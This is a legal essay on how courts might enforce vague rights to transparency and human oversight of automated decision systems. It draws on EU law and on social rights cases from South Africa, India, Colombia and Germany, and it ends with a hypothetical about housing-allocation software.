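# How courts might enforce vague AI rights such as transparency and human oversight

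## What the rights say and why judges hesitate to apply them

AI rights are the legal rights of people affected by AI or other automated systems, such as a loan applicant rejected by a scoring program or a claimant whose disability payment shrank after an agency bought new software. They may have a right to learn how the software shaped the decision or to have a person review it. A 1995 European directive already let people ask about the "logic involved" in the automatic processing of their data. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) recounts that even lawyers took little notice of this right and hardly anyone went to court over it. Similar rights now appear in EU regulations, an international treaty and national laws from Italy to South Korea, but how judges should apply them is disputed.

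An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or helps officials and firms make them. It may follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote, or it may use machine learning, where the program works out its own rules from past data. Transparency means that people can find out how a system works and judge how well it performs. For an individual, it usually takes the form of a meaningful explanation, which describes in plain language how the system reached a result, in enough detail for the person to understand and contest that result. Human oversight means involving a person who has the authority, information and time to correct or stop the system. Nearly all of the law is less exact than these definitions.

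### The wording

*The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) collects most of the main provisions, which have only a few key words.

| Provision | Key wording | Who owes the duty | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Whoever controls the data | In force; amendments to the GDPR under negotiation |
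| GDPR, Article 22 | "the right to obtain human intervention" in some fully automated decisions | Whoever controls the data | In force; amendments to the GDPR under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements | The organisation that uses the system | Applies since August 2026, with a catch |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively" | Mainly the system's maker | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
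| Council of Europe AI convention, Article 8 | "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" | Governments that join | Dates from 2024; not yet in force in November 2025 |
| US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | People should "understand how and why" a system contributes to outcomes | Nobody, in law | Dates from 2022; since abandoned |

The European entries could still change. The European Commission proposed changing the GDPR, including Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop that change. The Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

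The AI Act's timetable has also slipped. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, and gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026 according to the amended dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the regulation did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the article before December 2027.

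The White House science office published the Blueprint in October 2022 as non-binding guidance, and by November 2025 Shany was calling it "now-abandoned".

### One cut in support, under each text

*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. She received $130,000 in support from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. After a private vendor began using a proprietary algorithm, her support fell to $72,000 and she could no longer stay in her family home. Suppose she could invoke each provision in the table.

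Under Article 15 of the GDPR she could demand meaningful information. Edwards and Veale distinguish an explanation of the model as a whole from an explanation of how it treated one person, and in 2018 they could not tell from the text which of them the GDPR requires. The first might be a page on how the formula weighs different kinds of disability, while the second would tell her which of her answers cost her $58,000. The EU's Court of Justice has since begun to answer the question.

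She might do worse under Article 22. It covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a caseworker's signature on the vendor's figure might take her case outside it. Even if the cut were wholly automated, she might not be entitled to human review. The GDPR spells out that safeguard for decisions that rest on a contract or on the person's consent. For a decision that national law authorises, as a welfare decision may well be, the legislature need only lay down "suitable measures" to protect her interests. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds an explanation of the decision to the safeguards, but lawyers usually treat recitals as guidance rather than binding law. Even if she got a review, Article 22 doesn't specify what the reviewer must look at, so the reviewer could glance at the file and confirm the $72,000 figure.

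Article 86 of the AI Act would serve her better on one point. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system (European Commission, *Article 86*), so the caseworker's signature would not defeat her claim. Suppose the agency then wrote to her that the algorithm had scored her needs and that the score had set her budget. Would that be a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements, as the article requires? *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That is a sensible reading, but the article does not contain this test. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR overshadows it. Article 86 applies only where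 other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The maker of the system would also have duties under Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker must supply the system in a way that lets the caseworker understand its limits, stay alert to the habit of trusting its output, and override it. She decides when to override it. The article has a more exact rule for remote biometric identification, which picks people out by their faces or other bodily traits. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article has no comparable rule for systems that set Medicaid budgets.

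The convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, would help her even less. It obliges governments to "adopt or maintain measures", so a state that made its agencies mention the algorithm in their letters could argue that it had done enough. This vagueness was partly deliberate. Participants in the negotiations told Shany's research consultations that the drafters had considered a detailed list of rights but dropped it as politically unfeasible. The Blueprint's plain wording fits her situation best, but no court could order anyone to follow it.

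French lawmakers have shown that more precise drafting is possible. Edwards and Veale explain that under the Digital Republic Act of 2016 and a 2017 decree, an administrative body must tell a person who asks how far an algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it processed and where the data came from, what operations it carried out, and which parameters it applied to her situation, with their weights where appropriate. She would learn which answers cost her money, but not whether $72,000 was the right amount.

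For a court, a right is vague when its text alone does not settle what it requires in a given case. Every provision in the table is vague by that standard, though some are vaguer than others.

### Why judges hold back

Judges have met similar wording in constitutional social rights, which are rights to material goods such as housing, health care, food, water or social security. Christiansen (2008), in *Using Constitutional Adjudication to Remedy Socio-Economic Injustice*, notes that most national constitutions contain some social rights, but that courts seldom enforced them. Constitutional scholars largely held that these rights were not justiciable, meaning that courts could not, or should not, decide claims about them. Some drafters wrote that view into the constitution. Article 37 of India's constitution bars courts from enforcing its principles of social policy, although it gives the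 state a duty to apply them when making laws.

Much of judges' hesitation comes from the vague wording of rights. If a constitution guarantees adequate housing, a court must decide how much housing is required, for whom and by when, before it can say whether the government has fallen short. The text doesn't answer those questions, so a judge who does appears to be making law more than applying it.

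This leads to the complaint about democracy. Most countries don't elect their judges, so any ruling against a parliament's policy raises the question of why the judges' view should prevail. Christiansen observes that the question is more pressing for social rights, because the rulings concern policy and money. An order to build schools reaches much further into government than an order to stop excluding some children from them. Judges who take this concern seriously tend towards deference, which means giving weight to another body's judgment instead of forming their own.

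Critics also doubt that courts can do this work well. A lawsuit puts one claimant before the judge, who may not be typical of the people affected. The judge lacks the specialist staff that a legislature can use to gather facts, and the available remedies may be too narrow or politically inappropriate.

Judges also hesitate because their rulings can affect people who are not part of the case. In "The Forms and Limits of Adjudication" (1978), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller called a problem polycentric when its parts are so closely connected that a decision on one changes the rest. He compared it to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand shifts the tension across the whole. A court that orders a city to house one family may push another family, which has no lawyer in the case, down the waiting list.

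These objections are serious, but they would also count against "due process" and "equality", which are vague too and which judges apply routinely. Christiansen rejects the contrast between social rights, which cost money, and civil rights, which only require the state to stop doing something. His better argument is historical. Critics predicted that enforcing social rights would bankrupt countries or weaken the rule of law, but for decades nobody could check because no national court had enforced them systematically. South Africa's Constitutional Court then tried it under the post-apartheid constitution. (Courts in Colombia and India have also enforced social rights, in their own ways.) On Christiansen's account, the results by 2008 were modest. The court enforced social rights infrequently and less expansively than civil and political ones, and social welfare improved unevenly. He still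 considers South Africa the counterexample that had been missing from the debate over the critics' predictions.

### The same objections to AI rights

All of the objections arise again in West Virginia. "Meaningful" is no more exact than "adequate". A judge trained in law has to assess a formula, though Edwards and Veale point out that even researchers with the whole dataset find some kinds of bias hard to spot. Officials answer to an elected government for the public money at stake. If the total budget is fixed, the $58,000 that a court restores to one woman comes from other people on the programme. The problem of the untypical claimant may be worse for software than for housing. Edwards and Veale argue that a system's bias may show only across all its users, so many individual explanations could miss it.

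She still won. The federal district court applied due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which is as vague as any phrase in the table. By Katyal's account, the court found that the vendor had failed to use "ascertainable standards" because it gave no information about the factors in the algorithm and no individual reasons for the result. The court did not have to decide what the woman's care should cost or how a good algorithm would work, only that nobody could check this one. But this is a single trial court ruling on extreme facts. The case would have been much harder to decide if the vendor had provided a thin two-page summary, and disputes over whether an explanation is "meaningful" will probably look more like that.

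Courts may find AI rights easier to enforce than social rights because telling a claimant how a formula treated her, which takes staff time and some engineering, costs less than housing her. An order that leaves the budget alone also greatly weakens the objections about democracy and about third parties who are not before the court. Edwards and Veale thought that meaningful information was more technically feasible than people commonly assumed, although they allowed that adding explanations to some older systems might be infeasible. They also worried that such information might achieve little, and warned of a "transparency fallacy", an illusion of remedy that leaves people no better off.

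Human oversight is expensive because it requires paying reviewers who have the authority, information and time to overrule a machine. An agency that bought the software to save on caseworkers would have to hire some back. A judge who ordered that would be making the kind of spending decision that courts have been reluctant to take on in housing and health care cases.

Private ownership makes AI rights harder to enforce. People usually claim a right to housing against the state, but many automated systems belong to private firms, even where a public agency relies on them. Firms assert trade secrecy over how their systems work, which Katyal calls "information insulation", and the constitutional duties that bind a government often do not apply to them. Shany regards applying human rights to private actors as a major challenge for a body of law that states created to regulate states. The two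 EU regulations do bind companies directly, so he finds them closer to consumer protection than to human rights law. But a recital of the GDPR also allows for trade secrets, provided that the firm does not refuse the person all information, and it does not specify how much the firm may withhold.

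## Finding a right, a claimant and a defendant a court will accept

Before a judge considers what a "meaningful" explanation is, the claimant needs a right that the court enforces, permission to sue on it, and a defendant who answers for the decision and whom the court can reach. A claim can fail on any of these points before anyone examines the software.

### Relying on an older right

Article 37 of India's constitution stops judges from enforcing its social principles, but the Supreme Court got around this by reading some of them into Article 21, the enforceable right to life and personal liberty. In *Francis Coralie Mullin v. Administrator, Union Territory of Delhi* (1981), a woman detained without trial on suspicion of smuggling challenged rules that allowed her one family visit a month and restricted meetings with her lawyer. The court struck down the restrictions, reasoning that the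 right to life is a right to live with dignity, which includes adequate nutrition, clothing and shelter. Nobody in the case had asked for food or housing, but later claimants could rely on the passage.

In *Olga Tellis v. Bombay Municipal Corporation* (1985), the same reasoning gave limited help to people who did need housing. Bombay's authorities wanted to evict people living on pavements and in slums, who argued that they would lose their work. The court used the constitution's unenforceable principles to interpret the right to life, and agreed that it covers the means of earning a living. But it upheld the city's power to evict. The residents gained a delay until after the monsoon and a rule that the city should normally give notice. The court also told the city to offer other sites to people counted in a 1976 census, but let it evict them first.

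People affected by software can use the same method more easily, because courts in many countries already enforce rights that cover part of what "transparency" means. One is the right of access to public information, which a citizen relied on in Colombia's T-067 of 2025 to ask for the source code of a government app. The requester usually needn't show any injury, but the right mainly covers documents that public bodies hold, and getting them doesn't change the decision about the requester. Data protection law also applies to companies, but it works better for someone who wants to know what happened to her own data than for someone who suspects that a system treats a whole neighbourhood badly. A claim to fair procedure can overturn the decision itself, as it did for the woman in West Virginia whose Medicaid support fell. In the United States, however, the constitutional version binds only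 the government, so a tenant rejected by a private landlord's screening software could not use it.

A claimant who relies on an older right can draw on past rulings, a familiar procedure and remedies that judges are used to granting. But the court then interprets the older right rather than the new one. The West Virginia ruling was based on missing standards and missing reasons, so it gives little guidance on what a human reviewer would have had to do. If claimants keep winning this way, judges could go years without interpreting the new provisions on oversight. That matters little to a claimant who wants her care back, but other people will still not know what Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

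### Who may sue

In an ordinary lawsuit the injured person sues in her own name. She pays a lawyer and, in many countries, the other side's costs if she loses. She also has to know that she has a claim. Sergio Ramirez found out in 2011, when a California car dealer refused to sell to him because his name was on a "terrorist list". The credit agency TransUnion had used software that compared customers' first and last names with a US Treasury list, without checking dates of birth or anything else. If the dealer had made some other excuse, Ramirez would have had no reason to suspect a credit agency.

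European law only partly solves this problem. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions, but only those that fall under Article 22. If a caseworker's signature takes a decision outside that article, the organisation may no longer have to tell the person. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide about them, but that duty is among the postponed rules and starts in December 2027, more than a year after the right to an explanation formally took effect.

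India's public interest litigation lets people sue on behalf of others. In *S.P. Gupta v. Union of India* (1981), the Supreme Court held that any member of the public acting in good faith may do so for people whom poverty or disability keeps out of court. Judges later accepted letters as petitions and appointed commissioners to gather facts. A civil liberties group brought the country's right-to-food case this way. The procedure would suit claims about software, because an organisation with a statistician could look for bias across all of a system's users and sue without first finding a victim. But the people whose interests are at stake may lose control of the case, or never take part in it. In Delhi in the early 2000s, associations of homeowners and factory owners used public interest petitions to have slums cleared, often without the residents getting a hearing.

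Colombia's tutela still relies on an individual claimant but removes most of the expense. Anyone can file one without a lawyer, and the judge has ten days to rule. Judges can also protect rights that the claimant didn't plead. Two limits are important in disputes with technology companies. A judge must refuse a tutela if another court action would protect the right adequately. Tutelas are also normally brought against public authorities, and one can be brought against a private party only if that party provides a public service or seriously affects the collective interest, or if the claimant is subordinate to it or defenceless against it.

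### Esperanza Gómez against Meta

Both limits came up in *Sentencia T-256 de 2025* (2025), a ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court (the Corte Constitucional) on a dispute over an Instagram account. Esperanza Gómez Silva is a Colombian model who had also worked in pornography. Between March and mid-May 2021, Instagram removed at least 17 of her posts for offering "adult sexual services". On 16 May it deactivated her account, which had more than 5.4 million followers and on which she advertised for companies such as Netflix. She said she asked for it back about twenty times. Meta, which owns Instagram, told the court that its software removes most offending posts before anyone reports them and passes harder cases to human reviewers, whose decisions help train it.

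She filed a tutela in December 2021, and two judges in Cali refused to consider its merits. They held that she could have used the civil courts, and the first judge also held that a Colombian court could not give orders to a company based abroad. The Constitutional Court selected the case for review in 2022 but found that nobody had properly notified Meta Platforms, the American parent company, which had no address for legal papers in Colombia. In January 2023 the court annulled the proceedings and sent the case back to the first judge, who refused it again. The Constitutional Court ruled in June 2025, three and a half years after she filed a claim that should have taken ten days. In the meantime Meta had deleted a second account of hers.

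Meta argued that Colombian judges could not hear the case because Gómez lived in Miami, citing records showing that she had spent only 352 days in Colombia in four years. The court replied that a tutela judge's authority does not depend on where the claimant lives. The removal had clear effects in Colombia, where she had a home, a company and advertising contracts, and Instagram collected data there. The court also thought she had no adequate alternative. The consumer authority could award money but could not declare a breach of fundamental rights, and a civil suit would take too long. Meta's outside Oversight Board accepted appeals only from users with an active account.

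Facebook Colombia, the local subsidiary, argued that it was the wrong defendant because it only supported advertising sales. The court agreed and dismissed it from the case, since it neither wrote Instagram's rules nor could reverse a removal. Meta Platforms still had to answer the claim. A tutela against a private party requires the claimant to be in a subordinate position, and Gómez was in one because users cannot negotiate the terms they accept and the company that removes their posts also decides their appeals.

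The choice of right affected the choice of defendant. Colombia's data protection authority had decided in 2022 that Facebook Colombia shares responsibility for users' personal data with its parent, and the court left that decision in place, so a claimant who pleads data protection may have a defendant inside the country. Gómez relied on freedom of expression and equality, and had to bring a company in California into the case.

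None of the rights she pleaded is specifically about software. The court derived a duty of transparency from freedom of expression and due process, although due process was not among the rights in her original claim. It asked whether Meta's rules were clear and known in advance, whether they had a legitimate aim, and whether deleting the account was a suitable and proportionate way to achieve it. The rules were spread over linked pages, some only in English, and they treated emojis, regional slang and poses as possible signs of an offer of sex. The notices to Gómez named a policy without identifying the part she had broken. Preventing trafficking was a legitimate aim, but the court did not see how deleting these posts, which in its view offered no sexual services, would serve it. Meta also failed to explain why it had left similar accounts alone. Judge Natalia Ángel Cabo, who wrote the ruling,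 accepted that platforms may set rules but insisted that these "must be transparent", according to OBSERVACOM's *Historic ruling in Colombia on platform content moderation*.

The court found that Meta had violated five of her rights, but she got little from the ruling. The court treated the harm as complete, so it did not order Meta to restore the account, and it left any compensation to the civil courts. Most of the orders concern other users. Meta's notice *Colombian Constitutional Court* (2026), published on 6 April, reproduces the orders in English. *Meta Submits a Report to the Constitutional Court* (jhoanbaron, 2026) describes what Meta told the court it had done.

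| Order to Meta | Time allowed | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open a visible electronic channel for Colombian court papers | 15 days | Meta reported that it had |
| Publish the ruling's conclusions | 15 days | Published |
| Tell users whose accounts it deletes the reasons, how long it keeps their data and how to appeal | 3 months | Meta reported new guidance on contesting closures |
| Put its policies on nudity and sexual services in one place, in clear Spanish | 3 months | Meta reported that it had consolidated its terms and standards |
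| Report to the court on compliance | 6 months | Filed |

The court also ordered Meta to apply its rules transparently and consistently to Gómez's current account. It only urged Meta to write clearer rules on implicit sexual content, and invited it to publish regular reports on its moderation of Colombian users. jhoanbaron notes that Meta's report does not confirm that it published any, and counts this as a gap in compliance, but Meta had no obligation to accept the invitation.

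Meta has asked the full court to annul the judgment, and that request was still pending on 6 April 2026. Meta is complying in the meantime, but reserved all its rights in its notice. An annulment would remove the court's first broad ruling on how platforms moderate content.

The new channel for court papers has not ended the difficulty of finding an address for Meta. On 29 May 2026, more than seven weeks after Meta's report, a judge in Bucaramanga asked both Facebook Colombia and the communications ministry for an email address at which to notify Meta of another tutela (Juzgado Tercero Laboral Municipal de Bucaramanga, *Auto 852-I*, 2026). He may not have known about the channel, although the court had ordered Meta to make it visible.

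Other platforms have caused similar difficulties. T-453 of 2024 concerned a man whose account TikTok had closed on the ground that he was under thirteen. The Corte Constitucional (2024) had to annul that case too, because the lower courts had left out one of TikTok's owners. According to a brief from the Universidad de Palermo, César Lorduy, a former congressman, wrote to three email addresses at X about his suspended account, and X kept referring him to its own claims procedure. He then filed a tutela, and the court urged the president and Congress to create effective ways of dealing with foreign platforms, as Radio Santa Fe's *Corte Constitucional ordena al Gobierno y al Congreso crear políticas que fortalezcan* (2026) reported. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court was much tougher in 2024, when it suspended X, fined it almost 30 million reais and ordered it to appoint a legal representative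 in the country, according to T-256.

### Complaints and suits in the EU

EU law settles some of these questions in advance. The main routes are open to individuals on different dates.

| Route | Whom it concerns | What the person can get | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone who may have broken the Act | The authority takes the complaint into account | Since 2 August 2026, for rules that already apply |
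| Request under AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that used the system | An explanation of the system's role in the decision | Since 2 August 2026, though perhaps of no use before 2 December 2027 |
| Complaint under GDPR, Article 77 | Whoever handles the person's data | A decision that she can challenge in court | Since May 2018 |
| Suit under GDPR, Articles 79 and 82 | Whoever handles the person's data | A court order, or compensation | Since May 2018 |

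A complaint under the AI Act is the easiest to make. It goes to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products meet EU rules, and the complainant doesn't need to have been harmed. But the Act itself gives her no right to a decision, or to appeal if the authority does nothing. She can already complain about a banned practice, such as some kinds of social scoring, because the bans have applied since February 2025. She can't complain that a maker has ignored Article 14 on human oversight until that article applies.

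The Act does not name a court for someone who is refused an explanation. A national court would probably hear her case, because EU regulations apply directly and Article 86 expressly gives individuals the right to an explanation. She would have to use whatever procedure national law offers.

Under the GDPR she can sue, usually where she lives, which would have spared Gómez the argument about Miami. A claim against a public authority exercising its powers, however, has to go to the courts of that authority's country. If she complains to a data protection authority and hears nothing for three months, she can sue the data protection authority. Cross-border investigations can still take years. Starting in April 2027, an EU regulation adopted in 2025 will normally limit them to 15 months.

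The GDPR also helps people who don't know that they have a claim. The Court of Justice held in 2022, in a case against Meta, that national law may allow consumer associations to sue over data protection breaches without a mandate from any particular person. The AI Act is now also on the list of laws that approved associations can enforce through collective actions for consumers. In 2023 the court addressed whom to sue, in a case where a German bank had refused a loan because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision, but the lender did not know how the score was calculated. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the borrower can claim against the agency, which knows the formula.

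### When the court turns the claimant away

Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried the same kind of alert. Congress had passed a statute that let them sue, but in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of them lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute to bring it to court. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and those people could sue over the inaccurate alerts. No business had seen the false alerts in the other 6,332 files, and the Court's majority did not regard those alerts as a concrete harm. Many transparency claims would face the same problem, because claimants can't say what harm a system did until they learn how it works. In the EU, someone can sue for an explanation under the GDPR without proving harm, and needs to show damage only if she wants compensation.

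Vague wording can also deprive a claimant of the right to sue. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that Medicaid patients could not sue to enforce a federal provision on their choice of provider. The Court reasoned that Congress had not created an individual right clearly enough, and that the federal government usually responds to a state's breach by withholding money. An American statute that promised only "appropriate human oversight" of benefit systems might well fail the same test. The woman in West Virginia would still have her due process claim, so claimants have a strong practical reason to plead that older right as well.

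Some of the newest AI laws leave enforcement almost entirely to public authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. In both states the attorney general can seek penalties in court. Neither law lets members of the public sue over a breach, although SB 53 lets employees sue if a developer punishes them for reporting dangers. Public enforcement partly suits these laws, which aim mainly at catastrophic risks, because an attorney general has investigators and can sue without an injured claimant. But someone who reads a company's published framework and finds that the company ignored it can only write to the attorney general, who may decide not to act.

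## Turning a vague phrase into a test

A court that agrees to hear a claim still has to decide what the right requires. In social rights cases, judges have mostly replaced the vague wording with a narrower test. Some have asked whether the state's efforts were reasonable, some have set a minimum that everyone must receive, and German judges have checked how the state calculated its figures.

### Reasonableness review

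Irene Grootboom lived in Wallacedene, a shack settlement on the edge of Cape Town with no water supply, sewers or refuse collection. Some residents had been waiting up to seven years for low-cost housing. In late September 1998 she and others began moving onto vacant private land that was earmarked for such housing. The municipality paid for their eviction the following May, at the start of the rainy winter. The evictors came a day early and bulldozed and burnt the shacks. The families put up plastic sheeting on Wallacedene's sports field and went to court.

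South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right "to have access to adequate housing". The state must work towards that goal over time, as far as its budget allows, through "reasonable legislative and other measures". The Constitutional Court of South Africa, in *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom* (2000), built its test on the word "reasonable". Judges would not ask whether the government could have chosen better measures or spent its money more wisely. They would ask whether the housing programme had these features:

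- It gives each level of government clear tasks, with the money and staff to do them.
- It is coherent and capable of achieving the right.
- Officials carry it out reasonably, since a good plan on paper is not enough.
- It is flexible, and covers emergencies as well as short-, medium- and long-term needs.
- It does not exclude a significant part of society or ignore the people in most urgent need, even if the overall statistics are improving.
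- The government keeps it under review.

South Africa's programme had most of them. Pillay reports in *Implementation of Grootboom* that the government built 1,129,612 subsidised houses between 1994 and 2000, and the court called the programme a major achievement. It failed because it offered nothing to people who had no land and no roof, or who were living in a crisis, while they waited for a house. The Western Cape built about 22,000 houses a year while demand grew by 20,000, so the backlog could shrink by only 2,000 a year. At that rate, clearing the Cape Town area's shortage of about 206,000 homes would take more than a century. The court indicated that it might have accepted the lack of interim help if most people could have expected a house reasonably soon.

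Grootboom and her neighbours won the argument but got little from the judgment itself. The High Court had ordered shelter for the children and their parents, and suggested tents, portable latrines and a regular water supply as a minimum. The Constitutional Court replaced that order with a declaration that the programme had fallen short. It held that nobody could claim housing on demand, and pointed out that thousands of people still at Wallacedene lived in conditions just as bad. The families' practical gain came from an offer the government made on the day of the hearing: a marked site on the sports field, temporary structures meant to be waterproof, and basic water, sanitation and refuse services. The government then failed to deliver, and four months later the families had to return to court for an order that the municipality provide rudimentary services.

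### Twenty people on one water allowance

In *Grootboom*, the court at least found a fault in the government's programme. Critics of reasonableness review usually point to *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (2009), in which the Constitutional Court of South Africa ruled entirely for the city. In Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, old pipes leaked and many residents did not pay for water. The city relaid the pipes and gave each account 6,000 free litres a month. Residents could choose a yard tap limited to that amount or a prepaid meter, which shut off when the free water ran out and stayed off until the household bought credit. Five residents asked for 50 free litres per person per day, and each court that heard the case gave a different answer.

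| Decision | Free water per person per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| City policy, based on the national minimum standard | 25 litres, or 6,000 litres per household per month | The residents sued |
| High Court, April 2008 | 50 litres | The city had to supply it |
| Supreme Court of Appeal, March 2009 | 42 litres | The city had to rewrite its policy, as far as its resources reasonably allowed |
| Constitutional Court, October 2009 | No figure | The city's policy stood |

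The monthly allowance comes to about 200 litres a day. The court calculated that an average Johannesburg household of 3.2 people would have about 60 litres each, more than the residents were asking for. But in Phiri several households often shared one connection, and the average plot held 8.8 people, which leaves less than 23 litres each. Lindiwe Mazibuko's plot held 20 people, who would have had 10 litres each. The national standard was 25 litres per person, but the city could still meet it because the standard also allowed it to count by household.

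The city answered that it could not keep track of how many people lived on each plot, and that a larger allowance for everyone would mostly benefit small households. The court accepted both points and gave the city credit for revising its policy. Five months after the residents sued, the city decided to give an extra 4,000 litres a month to households on its register of the poor. Only 118,000 of at least 500,000 eligible households had registered by January 2007, and registration meant accepting prepaid meters. The court thought a judge might well have found the policy inflexible, and therefore unreasonable, if the city had never revised it.

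The ruling dismayed activists, according to *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others*, a case summary from ESCR-Net, a network of social rights groups. *Social Rights and Transformative Courts in the Global South* (Béchard-Torres, 2023) describes the South African approach as emphasizing process over substance. On this criticism, a city can win by showing that it studies the problem and keeps adjusting, even if the people who sued still don't have enough water. The residents had warned that if they lost, such lawsuits would be futile.

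The Constitutional Court of South Africa disagreed. A government that has to defend a policy must disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice, and the court thought this scrutiny had improved Johannesburg's policy. That is a fair reply, though it does little for a household with 10 litres of water per person. It would be a stronger reply in a transparency case, because a person who sues over an opaque computer system is seeking the documents themselves. The people of Phiri had sued for water, and the case file of more than 6,000 pages did not meet that need.

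### A minimum for everyone

The residents' request for a fixed number of litres resembled an older idea, the minimum core. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the main treaty on social rights, adopted it in 1990. Under the committee's version, every state must provide at least the minimum essential level of each right. If a significant number of people lack essential food, basic health care, basic shelter or basic schooling, the committee presumes that the state is in breach. The state can rebut the presumption only by showing that it has made every effort to use all its resources to meet those needs first. The minimum core is therefore not an absolute guarantee, and its main effect is to make the government explain why people are going without.

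In *Grootboom*, South Africa's Constitutional Court refused to adopt a minimum core for the right to housing, saying it lacked the information to define one. The UN committee had not specified exactly what that core was, even after more than a decade of reading government reports. People's needs also differ. Some need land, others need land and a house, and others need a loan. The court did accept that, with enough evidence, a minimum might help a judge decide whether the state's measures were reasonable.

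In the later *Mazibuko* case, the court refused more firmly to set a fixed amount. It read the constitution as giving people a claim to reasonable measures, not to a particular quantity. It added that elected governments are better placed than judges to set targets, and that a fixed number could be too rigid. The experts in the case had given several answers on how much water is sufficient, because the amount depends on how the water reaches people and what they use it for.

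The gap between 50 litres and 42 supports the court's caution. But the minister for water had already set a national figure of 25 litres, so it was evidently possible to choose a number. The court's stronger argument is about who should choose it. Where a government has set no minimum, that argument leaves people with nothing definite to claim.

Colombian judges have protected a minimum without stating it as a number. Béchard-Torres calls it the "vital minimum", from the Spanish *mínimo vital*. Judgment T-426 of 1992 concerned an older man whose pension claim the social security fund had not answered. The Constitutional Court acknowledged that the constitution names no right to subsistence, but inferred one from the rights to life, health, work and social security. People now rely on it in tutelas over unpaid wages, pensions and other income they need to live on. In SU-995 of 1999, a case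 about unpaid wages, the court held that the vital minimum is not the same as the legal minimum wage and depends on the person's circumstances. A judge can therefore decide within the tutela's ten days whether this claimant can live without this payment, without working out what a national programme would cost.

The weakness is that so much depends on the individual judge and claimant. Two people with the same income may get different rulings. It is also easier to protect someone who has lost a pension than someone who never had one, because the judge can see how much was lost and who should pay it.

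### Checking the state's calculation

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found a way to examine a welfare benefit closely without setting the amount itself. In 2005 the Hartz IV reform merged unemployment and welfare benefits and set the rate for a single person in western Germany at 345 euros a month, as ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010* recounts. Families on the benefit argued that it was too low. The constitution mentions no such benefit, but the court derived a right to a subsistence minimum from human dignity combined with the principle of the social state, as Egidy's *The Fundamental Right to the Guarantee of a Subsistence Minimum* explains.

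The constitution gives no figure either. In the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* (2010), the judges therefore said that they would reject the amount itself only if it was evidently insufficient, and they found that 345 euros was not. Because they could check the result only lightly, they examined the calculation much more closely, in four steps:

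1. Did the legislature aim to secure an existence in line with human dignity?
2. Did it choose a method suited to measuring what that costs?
3. Did it establish the relevant facts completely and correctly?
4. Could it justify every step of the calculation, including any departure from its own method?

The legislature also had to disclose its methods and figures, and would breach the right if it didn't.

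The government started with a 1998 survey of household spending. It took the poorest fifth of single-person households, left out those living mainly on welfare, and used the spending of the rest as a guide to what a person needs. The judges accepted this method and declined to consider whether another group, such as the second-poorest tenth, would have been better.

The government then cut percentages from several categories to remove luxuries such as furs, sports boats, gliders and tax advice. The judges objected that the survey did not record those items separately, so nobody knew whether poor households had bought any. The government had also cut 15 per cent from electricity, because some people heat their homes with it, and 80 per cent from vehicle parts, a category that included bicycle parts, but it could not show where either percentage came from. It had left out spending on education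 altogether. Children under 14 received 207 euros, 60 per cent of the adult rate, although nobody had worked out what children need. The judges rejected the calculation, and the legislature had to redo it.

The German Federal Constitutional Court did not raise the benefit. The economist Wolfgang Franz concluded in *New rules for Hartz IV* (2010) that the ruling gave no basis for a general increase, and in January 2011 the single person's rate rose by five euros, from 359 to 364. Bittner expressed the main criticism in the title of a commentary, *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency in an Ideal World*. If dignity requires little more than a consistent calculation, a careful government can justify a lower benefit than a careless one, and may even pick the amount first. The draft law set the rate at 345 euros before the government had published its detailed reasoning, but the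 court held that this order did not matter as long as reliable figures supported the result.

### A leaflet about housing software

Suppose a city allocates social housing with software that scores 9,000 applicants from 0 to 100 and ranks them. The city publishes only a leaflet, which explains that a computer program considers housing need, time on the list and ties to the city. A woman who shares one room with her two children falls from 40th place to 610th when the city starts using the software, and the staff can't tell her why. She sues under the country's constitution, which guarantees "transparency about automated systems".

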